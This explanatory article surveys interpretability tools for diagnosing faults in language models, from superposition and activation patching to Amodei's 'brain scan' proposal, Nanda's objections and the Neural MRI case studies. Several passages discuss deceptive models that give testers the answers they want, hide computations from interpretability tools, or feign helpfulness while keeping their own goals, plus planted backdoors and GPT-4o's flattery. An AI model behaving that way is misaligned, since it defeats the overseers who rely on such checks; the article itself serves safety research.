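# Whole-model diagnostic tools for inspecting the internal states of neural networks

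## What is inside a neural network and what a whole-model view would cover

Whole-model diagnostic tools are methods for examining the inside of a neural network to find out what, if anything, is wrong with it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by a training process rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers design the training but don't choose the resulting numbers, and nobody can fully explain those numbers in the large language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers therefore learn about a model mostly by trying it out. Interpretability researchers study the internals instead, and some people in and around the field, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, have compared the instrument they want to a brain scan.

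### The parts of a language model

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. Google's Gemma 4 models, the largest of which has 31 billion weights, still use it (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One version of Meta's Llama model, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises step by step. A last operation converts the final list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole model again for the next.

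The running list of numbers at each token is called the residual stream. Layers add their outputs to it through two kinds of component, attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention heads carry information between tokens. Each head computes a "query" and a "key" for every token, and the better one token's query matches another's key, the more the head copies from the second token to the first. It can copy only from the same token or earlier ones. An MLP works on each token separately. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a simple function to every entry, and shrinks the result back to the original length. A common choice of function, ReLU, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The entries of the longer list are the MLP's neurons.

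Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer in two lines. With h for the residual stream as the layer receives it, and leaving out a rescaling step, they come to this:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h(next) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each head and MLP adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the starting list plus all the outputs added so far. This makes transformers unusually easy to analyze, because a researcher can examine what each component contributed to the sum.

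A small model described in *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024) has 26 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 2,304 numbers per token, and about 2.6 billion weights in all.

### Weights, activations and dispositions

Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They stay the same for every user and every prompt. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer while processing one piece of input, and it changes with the input. Chris Olah's 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likens the weights to a compiled program and the activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. In the small Gemma model, the residual stream yields 26 × 2,304 = 59,904 numbers per token, or about 60 million for a thousand-token prompt, not counting those inside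 the heads and MLPs.

A fault in a model is often a disposition, meaning what the model would do on inputs that nobody has tried, rather than a particular weight or activation. Suppose a model would explain how to make a poison if a user phrased the request in one peculiar way. The model has that disposition even if nobody ever types the sentence. Amodei writes that experiment is currently the only way to discover jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions.

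Testing can cover only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. The small Gemma model has a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens, which allows roughly 10^54 inputs of ten tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and real prompts run to thousands of tokens. Barez and colleagues write that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent.

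The weights offer a way round this, at least in principle. They are a finite description that determines what the model will do on every input, apart from the random draw that picks each token. Olah bases his case for interpretability on this fact, and compares the work to an engineer learning what a large program does by studying its code instead of running it on every input. Studying a network this way takes a lot of work. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he guessed that the largest piece of a network anyone had carefully understood held about 50,000 weights, when the largest language models already had hundreds of billions.

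### Recording without understanding

Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy every weight and every activation exactly, for as many inputs as they choose to run, so none of this difficulty comes from a lack of data. No brain scanner records a brain this completely. One voxel of a functional MRI image, a cube about a millimetre across, covers one to two million neurons and other cells, according to the neuroscience paper *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance*. The scanner also measures changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of cells. According to Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, researchers routinely use the responses of every neuron in a network to millions of inputs. The note lists this full recording first among the advantages of studying artificial networks.

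A complete recording of a neural network's internal states is only a very long table of numbers, and understanding the network requires much more. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it. The comparison with medicine is therefore a little misleading, because neurologists would welcome a better scanner, while researchers can already record everything inside a neural network but lack the skill to interpret the recording.

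### Features and superposition

The typical neuron in a language model responds strongly to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to read the model neuron by neuron. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads do the same. A readable neuron, as Barez and colleagues describe it, would give a large value at the word "blue", for example, and stay near zero elsewhere, and changing its value by hand would shift the model's output towards or away from blue things. Researchers have found some neurons like this, mostly in networks that process images, but they seem to be rare in language models. The parts that engineers designed are evidently poor units for explaining what the network has learned.

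Many researchers now look instead for features, which are directions in activation space that stand for concepts. If an activation had only two numbers, it would be a point on a sheet of paper, and a feature would be an arrow from the centre of the sheet. Researchers measure how strongly the concept is present by how far the point lies along the arrow. If the arrow has length one, they calculate this distance by multiplying the matching entries of the point and the arrow and adding the products.

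A network can represent each feature as a direction in the space of its activations. If these directions are all at right angles, the strength of one feature does not affect the reading of another, but the network can hold only as many features as its activations have numbers. A flat sheet, for example, has two dimensions, so only two arrows on it can be at right angles to each other. In superposition, a network stores more features than this limit allows by using directions that partly overlap.

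Two neurons could hold three concepts, say Paris, rain and irony, with arrows 120 degrees apart at (1, 0) for Paris, (−0.5, 0.87) for rain and (−0.5, −0.87) for irony. When only Paris is active, at full strength, the activation is (1, 0). The reading is then 1 for Paris and −0.5 for both rain and irony, though neither is present. The table shows the other cases.

| Active concepts | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Paris reading | Rain reading | Irony reading |
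|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Rain | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Irony | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Paris and rain | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one concept is active, the overlap causes no error, because a ReLU turns each −0.5 into zero and leaves the correct reading. When two are active, both come out at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as if none were. Superposition is therefore useful only when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time.

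*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can find such arrangements by itself. The researchers trained very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When the features were equally important and each was active only 5 percent of the time, the network stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. For three equal features, the best arrangement is the triangle in the example.

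The two neuron columns in the table show why single neurons are hard to read. Neuron 1 gives −0.5 for both rain and irony. It gives 0.5 when Paris and rain occur together, and it would give the same value for Paris alone at half strength. A neuron is one fixed axis in a space where the meaningful arrows point in other directions, so a single coordinate can reflect several of them, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Anyone who knows the arrows can resolve the ambiguity. Nobody knows them in a real model, so researchers have to estimate them, for instance with small networks called sparse autoencoders, which they train for this purpose.

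It is uncertain how far this geometric picture holds for large models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work in which neurons took on several meanings even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own, and other work on concepts that do not lie along a single direction. A tool that searches for directions could miss those concepts.

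### Changing the internals to test a reading

Even a correct reading leaves open whether the model makes any use of the thing read. To find out, researchers intervene.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another run to see whether the output changes. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The result concerns only the difference between the two prompts, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that it doesn't show how the model behaves on other kinds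 of prompt. It can also understate a component's importance, because in some models other components partly compensate when a researcher disables one.

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations to change what it does. In the two-neuron example, adding the rain arrow twice to Paris at (1, 0) changes the activation to (0, 1.73). This raises the rain reading from −0.5 to 1.5, but also unintentionally reduces the Paris reading to zero. Such side effects are likely when features overlap. In real language models, researchers have found a direction that can push a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

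### Three senses of "whole-model"

"Whole-model" can mean that an inspection covers all components of the network, all inputs it may receive, or all faults it may have. People who call for a scan of the whole model tend to want all three, but a tool can provide one kind of coverage without the other two.

A full recording of one run covers every head, MLP and layer, but only for a single prompt. Attribution graphs, which diagram how features influenced one another on the way to one output, have the same limit even though they run through all the layers. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe these graphs as accounts of a specific example, and regard the stray connections that superposition creates between features as a central obstacle to explaining the model in general.

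A claim can also cover all inputs if it is modest enough. Suppose a researcher reads the weights and finds that every weight leading out of one neuron is zero. That neuron cannot affect the output on any input, including the 10^54 that nobody will test. But the finding covers only one neuron among hundreds of thousands, and it reveals no fault.

A team that talks to a model for a month with no checklist is looking for all faults, and might notice any that appear, such as lies, bad arithmetic or leaked personal data. But the team covers only a few thousand inputs and examines none of the model's components. An automatic deception detector that runs on every conversation a company's customers have covers far more inputs but only one fault, and it doesn't cover inputs that no customer has sent yet.

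The most ambitious proposal for a whole-model view is a complete list of the model's features. Elhage and colleagues argue that such a list would let researchers make claims about everything the network represents, and so might help them catch problems nobody had thought to look for. They also recognize that the list would not be enough. A model that can follow a crime novel has to represent deception, so finding a deception feature does not prove that anything is wrong with the model. Researchers would also need to know which computations involve the feature. Their account would have to hold for the full range of inputs, including unusual ones, because an explanation that works on a narrow sample may fail outside it.

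In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah also described less demanding goals. If nobody can understand a whole model, researchers might understand one part of it well enough to tell whether the model is being manipulative at a given moment. Failing that, they might have some chance of catching some problems, which would at least let developers who find one start over.

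## The proposal to scan AI models and what a diagnostic test needs

### Amodei's brain scan

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei describes Anthropic's long-run aim as a "brain scan" for the most advanced models, a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. His examples include tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit, and the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. He wants to look inside models because a deceptive one may give whatever answers its testers hope for, and he likens relying on those answers to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists.

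Developers would scan a model, try to correct any faults with further training, and scan it again, much as a doctor orders an MRI, prescribes a drug, and orders a second MRI to track the disease. Amodei thought such tests would probably become a key part of how Anthropic checks and releases its most capable models.

If developers retrain a model until its scan comes back clean, they may only have taught it to have faults that the scan misses. This risk has no close parallel in medicine. In a footnote, Amodei says developers should therefore treat the scan like a hidden exam. He wants them to be very hesitant to train a model directly on the readings, and to avoid using the scan too often during one training run, because each use leaks a little information about the test into the training. A developer following this advice could repeat the cycle only a few times.

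Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (between 2030 and 2035). Anthropic had a nearer and somewhat more modest goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei feared that even this might be late, because he thought AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

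He did not want governments to require scans yet. The practice was so undeveloped, he wrote, that nobody could say what a law should require of companies. He preferred a rule making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

### Olah's audits

The idea of a checkup before release is older than the essay. Hubinger (2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long conversations with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warns that the account is his own interpretation. In this account, developers apply every interpretability tool they have to a finished model to see what it has learned. If they find something dangerous, they discard the model and train another. Olah called this a "mulligan", the golf term for a free second shot. Ideally, developers would start the audits much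 earlier and continue them as they built more capable systems.

Olah's team wanted tools that would find problems reliably, and they measured their progress with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly alters a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the altered network and has to identify the change using interpretability tools alone, without looking at any of the images it gets wrong. Unlike with an ordinary model, somebody knows the right answer, so the second researcher's conclusion can be checked. Amodei cites a later, similar exercise at Anthropic in which several teams found a planted fault, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

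Hubinger says the audit could help a good deal with ordinary faults, as long as the model is not actively trying to deceive the tools. This limit matters because deception is high on Amodei's list of things to find.

In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said that having 1,000 people systematically audit models did not seem entirely crazy. He added that they might not need to examine everything, just as a doctor who knows that the problem is in the heart doesn't have to study the foot. An auditor worried about manipulation could concentrate on the parts of a model that handle social reasoning. This works only if the auditor has a trustworthy overview of where those parts are.

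Olah thought audits could be useful even if they miss many faults, because repeating them on successive models could give society a sense of how common safety problems are. Estimating this requires knowing what fraction of faulty models the auditors catch. If they find faults in 3 out of 20 models and normally catch half, about 6 are probably faulty. If they normally catch a tenth, all 20 might be faulty, since even then they would find only about 2 on average.

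### Certifying a model from a list of its features

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues hoped for a complete list of a model's features. Researchers could also use such a list to certify that the model is safe, if they could show that no feature on it was dangerous.

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, explains why a list would be so valuable. Developers would like to claim that a model will never lie or never manipulate its users. Machine learning researchers normally measure something much weaker, the average result over a sample of typical inputs. With harm(x) for the harm a model does on input x, the two claims are:

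Usual test: the average of harm(x) over typical inputs is low.

Safety claim: harm(x) = 0 for every possible input x.

Nobody can check every x. A list of features would be long but finite, so researchers could check every feature instead. Olah calls this "a vague, highly speculative idea" and says it has a significant chance of not working.

A list of a model's features with none labeled harmful would prove the model safe only if the list were complete, every label were correct, and individually harmless features could not combine to cause harm.

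A complete list of a model's features is a long way off. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of the features. A list with 99 percent of a billion features would still lack 10 million, and a dangerous one could be among them. No one has an independent count of features that would show when the list was complete.

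Labels can be wrong because researchers write them after looking at a sample of inputs. In a 2021 experiment with the language model BERT, researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a convincing pattern. When they used a different set of texts, other kinds of sentence activated the neuron most. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) cites this as evidence against interpretability in general. It is weaker evidence against lists of features, since superposition is already a reason to expect single neurons to have several meanings. But feature labels are also based on samples, so they could fail in the same way.

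Harmless features can combine into harmful behaviour. A model writing a fraudulent email may need to represent banks, urgency and web links, all of which it also needs for honest work. A checker could look at combinations as well as single features, but a billion features form about 5 × 10^17 pairs, and there are far more combinations of three or more. The list was supposed to avoid numbers this large.

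Olah hopes that features will turn out to be organized, so that a person could understand a model through its structure, as one understands a large database. Image networks, for instance, have many curve detectors that are rotated copies of one another. He told 80,000 Hours that this symmetry made the curve-detecting circuits 50 times simpler to describe. The same 50-fold reduction would leave 20 million groups to check in a model with a billion features. Olah expects similar families in language models, though superposition has made them much harder to find there.

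So the argument is valid, but nobody has established any of its three premises. The third looks false as stated, and repairing it would require an account of how features work together across the whole model.

### Nanda's objection: too unreliable to find deception

Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. In May 2025, he publicly gave up the view that a deceptive AI could easily fake its words but would struggle to fake its thoughts, so that safety depends on reading the thoughts. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) agrees that words are poor evidence, but argues that people who hold this view apply a strict standard to behavioural tests and forget to apply it to interpretability.

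Current tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no record of what happens inside a model to check the tools' results against. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd rules and half-learned habits alongside tidier mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception would be one of the tidier mechanisms, but can't be sure. The hardest task is to show that a model has no mechanism for deception, because a researcher who finds none may have overlooked it. Nanda doesn't know whether understanding 90 percent of the model, or 99.99 percent, would be enough to rule it out. A capable AI might also learn to arrange its computations so that researchers' tools can't interpret them.

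A commenter on his post suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 percent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden in it. This would make a complete list unnecessary, because the developer would release the explained part as a new model. Another commenter answered that existing explanations cover more like 20 to 50 percent of the tiny pieces of a model they address. Nanda added that "understood" parts may carry information nobody has noticed, and that he didn't know what might emerge when many parts that each make sense work together.

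Another commenter argued that developers don't need a complete inventory of a model's features. In the commenter's view, a nearly safe and very capable AI will either help its developers make the next model safer or pretend to help while protecting its own goals, so developers need only find out whether deception is low and falling from one model to the next, or high and rising. This would be much easier than listing every feature, but it assumes these are the only two possibilities, and it still requires an instrument that can measure deception in a model that may be hiding it.

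Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the title of the post suggests. Nanda uses "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he is thinking of AI far more intelligent than people. Amodei promises a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. A scan that found 80 percent of faults might satisfy Amodei's description but would fall far short of Nanda's standard. Nanda recommends continuing to invest in interpretability as one of several layers of defence, because a flawed method still helps if it tends to fail in different cases from the others.

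Nanda has since moved further from the ambitious goal. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, he said he thought the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that his team had stopped pursuing complete understanding and now favoured work it could test on current models, using measurable tasks tied to particular safety goals.

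### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection: the wrong level of detail

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and his co-author Laura Hiscott think researchers are studying AI models at the wrong scale. They see no more reason to explain a model neuron by neuron than to forecast the weather by following every molecule of air. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte. An explanation that fits in a person's mind would have to be about a billion times smaller than the model. If that were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place.

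A summary could keep the main patterns but drop the exceptions, where the danger often lies. Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. When the researchers slightly changed the task's format, those components accounted for it less well. Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the returns from a decade of such work to be "roughly nonexistent".

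The compression argument is a strong objection to trying to understand a whole model at once, but a diagnosis can be much shorter than an explanation. A radiologist can report a broken wrist without explaining how the rest of the body works, and a test for one fault in a model could return a single number. The point about exceptions is harder to answer, because jailbreaks are exceptions by nature and a scan that summarized only typical behaviour would miss many of them.

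Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies to sceptics in general without naming these two. Potts, a linguist at Stanford, argues that neural networks are closed systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists have not given up on understanding those. He also disputes the claim that the field has produced nothing, citing, for example, two researchers who in 2013 used a new method of analysis to find a better image classifier than any before it. Most of his examples concern improving models, however, and he concedes that he has no success story on safety. When a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody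 used the model's internals to detect the problem or work out how to fix it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott would work from the top down, starting with patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty. They even accept Amodei's comparison to an MRI, because a real MRI shows blood flow and active regions without tracing thoughts neuron by neuron. Olah had already warned in 2023 that a researcher who searches a network for a particular concept will easily find something correlated with it. In an image network, a layer that detects snouts, fur and eyes contains enough information to predict a dog's head very accurately, even if the network only combines these features in a later layer. A researcher testing the earlier layer would wrongly conclude that it detects dog heads. Nanda, asked about the top-down methods, said that his forecast had included them and that he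 would be shocked if simple classifiers of activations gave more than 99 percent confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

### What a diagnostic test must supply

These disputes are partly about how good a scan would have to be. Medical researchers have standard ways of measuring this, which start with a defined condition. Appendicitis is inflammation of the appendix, so it is clear what a CT scan for it should detect. "Power-seeking" is much vaguer. It could mean that a model asks for more computer access than a task needs, that it would take such access if nobody were watching, or that it has a lasting goal that power would serve. A scan might detect one of these and miss the others.

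The researchers then need an independent way to find out who has the condition. For appendicitis, a pathologist can examine the removed appendix under a microscope, and doctors can follow the patients who had no operation to see whether they recover. The person making this judgement should not rely on the scan, because the scan would then be checked against its own result. With AI models, researchers can plant a fault so that they know it is there. For faults that arise on their own, they can sometimes confirm a reading by getting the model to misbehave, but a model that behaves well in every trial may still have the fault.

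A diagnostic test also needs a reference range, the spread of readings found in sound cases. Radiologists have traditionally been suspicious of an appendix more than 6 millimetres wide, yet many healthy ones are wider. For blood tests, laboratories commonly set the range to include the middle 95 percent of healthy people, so 1 healthy person in 20 falls outside it on any one test. The more readings a scan takes, the more false abnormalities it produces. A healthy person who has 20 unrelated tests has a 64 percent chance of at least one abnormal result (1 − 0.95^20). If researchers applied the same rule to 30 million features, about 1.5 million would look abnormal in a sound model. It is unclear which models should count as sound, and whether a range from one model applies to a larger one.

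Two numbers describe how often the test is right. Sensitivity is the share of faulty cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of sound cases that it flags by mistake. Suppose researchers have 40 models with a planted fault and 200 without, and a scan gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 10. They can choose the score at which the scan raises an alarm:

| Alarm raised at | Faulty models flagged | Sensitivity | Sound models flagged | False positive rate |
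|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 36 of 40 | 90% | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| 8 or more | 24 of 40 | 60% | 4 of 200 | 2% |

A developer can make almost any scan more sensitive by accepting more false alarms, so neither sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate means much alone. The probability that an alarm is correct also depends on how common the fault is among the models tested.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a scan catches at least 99.9 percent of faulty models, researchers would have to test it on about 3,000 faulty models without a miss. They could plant faults in that many small models, but far fewer than 3,000 leading models exist, and the result for planted faults might not hold for faults that arise naturally.

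Finally, the result has to change what somebody does. A surgeon may use a CT scan to decide whether to operate or send the patient home. An AI developer could respond to a bad reading by watching the model more closely, training it further, delaying its release or starting again. Closer monitoring is cheap enough to justify an alarm score of 5 in the table, even though 15 percent of sound models would be monitored needlessly. Discarding a leading model costs far more, so a developer would first want a much lower false positive rate or confirmation from a different test.

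## Neural MRI: a scan built from standard measurements

Neural MRI (Model Resonance Imaging) is an open-source program that examines small language models in five modes named after brain scans. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) introduces the program as the first working instrument of a new discipline meant to do for AI models what medicine does for people. The discipline has 15 branches, from Model Anatomy to Model Epidemiology.

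Jihoon Jeong trained as a physician, is an affiliate professor at the Korean research university DGIST, and invests in AI companies. He lists several AI models as research collaborators, including a Claude model called Cody that he credits with implementing Neural MRI and with the case experiments. The program runs on TransformerLens, an existing library for reading and changing a transformer's activations, and handles models of up to about 8 billion weights. Jeong argues that the measurements, which he doesn't claim to have invented, become useful for diagnosis when someone reads them together, as a radiologist reads several images of one brain.

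### The five modes

A hospital MRI scanner can make several kinds of image of the same head, each showing a different property of the tissue. Neural MRI uses the names of five of these image types.

| Mode | What the hospital scan shows | What Neural MRI computes |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Anatomy, with clear contrast between grey and white matter | The number and arrangement of layers, attention heads and weights |
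| T2 | Fluid and swelling | Statistics of the weights in each layer |
| fMRI | Changes in blood oxygen during a task | The size of the activations while the model processes a prompt |
| DTI | Nerve tracts, from the movement of water along them | How much the answer changes when the program corrupts an activation |
| FLAIR | Damage that bright fluid would otherwise hide | Several signs of unusual activity |

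Jeong calls this mapping "deliberate and precise", though he concedes that the correspondences are imperfect. Some are much better than others.

T1 mode needs no prompt and reports the model's design, which the developers chose before training. Unlike a hospital T1 image, which differs between patients and may show a tumour or shrunken tissue, Neural MRI's T1 output is identical for all models of the same design. A copy of Gemma trained to lie would get the same result as the original.

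T2 mode does depend on training. For each part of each layer, it computes the mean, variance, overall size and kurtosis of the weights. Kurtosis measures how far the extreme values stand out from the rest. The mode flags a layer as possibly dead if its weights hardly vary. Like a hospital T2 scan, it checks the condition of the material instead of its layout. But doctors know a good deal about how fluid in the brain affects a patient, while Jeong offers no comparable evidence about how unusual kurtosis affects a model.

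The fMRI mode most closely matches its medical namesake. It records activations during a run and maps them by layer and token. The user can compare maps for different prompts, much as neuroscientists compare brain activity during different tasks. Neither method can show that the task depends on the active regions. In a transformer, the size of an activation is an especially unreliable guide to importance, because the network rescales the residual stream before it enters each component.

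Neural MRI's DTI mode is poorly named after diffusion tensor imaging, which maps the brain's wiring, because engineers already know how the parts of a transformer connect. The mode corrupts the activations at one layer and token at a time and measures how the probability of the correct answer changes, which is a form of activation patching. It is more like experiments in which neuroscientists briefly disrupt one area of the brain to see what the person can no longer do. Unlike diffusion imaging, it provides evidence about causes, though only for the prompt in use.

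A hospital FLAIR image suppresses the signal from the fluid around the brain so that nearby damage stands out. Neural MRI's version shares the aim of making abnormalities easier to see, but little else. Instead of suppressing a signal, it checks for attention that is unusually even or unusually concentrated, very large activations, neighbouring layers with nearly identical outputs, and places where the model's confidence in its next token suddenly drops.

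### The report and its grades

After a session, the program writes a three-part report that follows radiologists' conventions. "Findings" lists the measurements, "Impression" gives an interpretation of them, and "Recommendation" lists next steps. One of Jeong's sample findings is that a 12-layer model concentrated its attention in layers 8 to 11 while completing a sentence about the capital of France. The sample impression is that this is consistent with normal recall of facts, and the recommendation is to scan the model again with adversarial versions of the prompt.

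The program also has a set of standard prompts, which Jeong compares to a neurologist's bedside examination. They include tests of factual recall, chains of logic and ambiguous instructions, as well as attempts to provoke known failures. If a model recalled a fact using layers 2 to 4 instead of the expected layers 8 to 11, the report would recommend a closer look.

Each finding gets one of four grades:

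| Grade | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Within the expected range for this design and class of model | None |
| Mild | A deviation the model can tolerate | Monitor |
| Moderate | Likely to affect the output in some situations | Investigate further |
| Severe | Significant damage to structure or function | Intervene |

The grades depend on an expected range, and nobody has established one. Jeong acknowledges this and says the program therefore errs on the side of flagging. He says a Moderate grade is a signal for a person to take a look, not a diagnosis. The scale is also unsettled, since the automated report in the first published case graded two modes "Notable" and one "Warning", neither of which is among the four grades.

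### A healthy model and the choice of a reference

Jeong tested Neural MRI in four cases. All four used the prompt "The capital of France is", and the second also used other kinds of prompt. Case 1 was meant to show what a healthy model looks like. Jeong ran all five modes on Gemma-2-2B, a small model with 26 layers.

T1 mode found nothing unusual and counted 3.205 billion weights, while Google's figure is about 2.6 billion. The difference is almost exactly the size of the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers (256,128 × 2,304, or about 590 million), so the program probably counted the table twice, once at the network's input and once at its output.

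The fMRI map showed activity changing smoothly from early to late layers. In DTI mode, only 9 percent of the components lay on what Jeong calls the critical path. In FLAIR mode, anomaly scores were elevated but uniform across the layers, which Jeong interpreted as consistent with a well-trained model handling a simple prompt. He could equally have interpreted the elevated scores as a sign of trouble. He had picked Gemma as the healthy example before scanning it, and no independent test had established that it was healthy.

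In Case 2, he ran the fMRI and DTI modes on Gemma and two models of similar size, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, with prompts for factual recall, logical reasoning and creative writing. Gemma's activity was spread over all its layers, while nearly all of Llama's was in the first two MLPs. Qwen's peaked in the early MLPs, with a second, smaller rise in the middle layers.

The DTI results differed too. Out of a maximum of 1, the importance of Llama's first MLP was 0.997 and that of Qwen's first attention block was 1.000. Gemma relied on attention and MLPs about equally. The program counted two critical pathways in Gemma, four in Qwen and six in Llama.

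Jeong concludes that the same scans can support opposite diagnoses, depending on which model is the standard of health. Llama's concentration in two layers looks like a disease if Gemma is the standard, while Gemma looks wastefully diffuse if Llama is. The data can't show which model to use as the reference. Medicine has a similar problem, but a laboratory can at least test thousands of people who are well by other measures. Jeong had three models, each from a different company, and no outside measure of health.

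Jeong had run into this before in a survival game for AI agents, where the model Mistral 7B survived 95 percent of the time when told to play one character and 15 percent when told to play another. He first classified this sensitivity as a disorder. He later withdrew the diagnosis, comparing it to diagnosing heart disease from an irregular heartbeat that appears only on a treadmill, and noted that the experiment had no definition of normal behaviour.

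His remedy for the reference problem is to describe models on several scales, such as how concentrated their activity is and whether they depend more on attention or on MLPs, instead of calling them normal or abnormal. Deviations would be measured only against the model's own earlier state or against a well-defined group of models with the same design. This makes good sense for tracking changes during fine-tuning, but it doesn't help with a fault that was there at the first scan, because the fault would be part of the baseline. For example, a tendency to flatter users that developed early in training would look like the model's usual condition.

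### Thirty disturbances with no effect

In Case 3, Jeong compared Gemma only with itself. He disturbed ten components, the attention block and the MLP in each of five layers, in three ways: setting the component's output to zero, doubling it, and replacing it with its average value. The program makes these changes during a single run without changing the weights.

None of the 30 disturbances changed the model's top prediction. Zeroing the MLP in layer 20 (counting from 0) had the largest effect. It shifted a logit, the raw score behind a token's probability, by 0.91. The probability of the top prediction rose from 20.7 to 24.7 percent. Jeong concludes that no single component is a point of failure and that Gemma has a robust design, but he tested only 10 of the model's 52 such components.

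Jeong then used activation patching to measure how much of the original answer each activation from the uncorrupted run would restore in a corrupted run. When the corrupted prompt named Poland instead of France, restoring late MLPs helped most, with recovery scores of 0.767 for layer 22, 0.698 for layer 18 and 0.488 for layer 19. When he replaced the meaningful words with noise, the early layers, 0 to 5, mattered most. He infers that early layers carry the structure of the sentence and late layers hold the facts, which is plausible for the one sentence he tested.

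Gemma-2-2B answered "a" under all 30 disturbances. It is a base model, trained only to continue text, and it continued the sentence as if to write something like "The capital of France is a city on the Seine". A broken model that replied "a" to everything would also pass this test. Jeong notes that 30 identical predictions might indicate rigidity instead of robustness, and proposes separate scores for keeping an answer when it should stay the same and changing it when it should change.

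### Before and after instruction tuning

Jeong bases his strongest claim on Case 4. He compared the base versions of all three models with their instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to follow requests, and counted a failure whenever a disturbance changed the top prediction. He describes the test as 24 disturbances per model, on eight components, but for the base version of Gemma he reused the 30 from Case 3.

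| Family | Base model: answer and probability | Base model: failures | Tuned model: answer and probability | Tuned model: failures | Jeong's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | "a", 20.7% | 0 of 30 | "Paris", 20.2% | 8 of 24 | Degradation |
| Llama-3.2-3B | "Paris", 24.4% | 4 of 24 | "Paris", 69.8% | 2 of 24 | Improvement |
| Qwen2.5-3B | "Paris", 45.1% | 3 of 24 | "Paris", 51.1% | 3 of 24 | Immutability |

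When tuned Gemma failed, its output changed from "Paris" to a colon or a pair of asterisks, which chat models use to format their replies. Jeong thinks the tuning taught Gemma the fact and the formatting together, so the two now compete. He calls the result iatrogenic, a medical term for harm caused by treatment.

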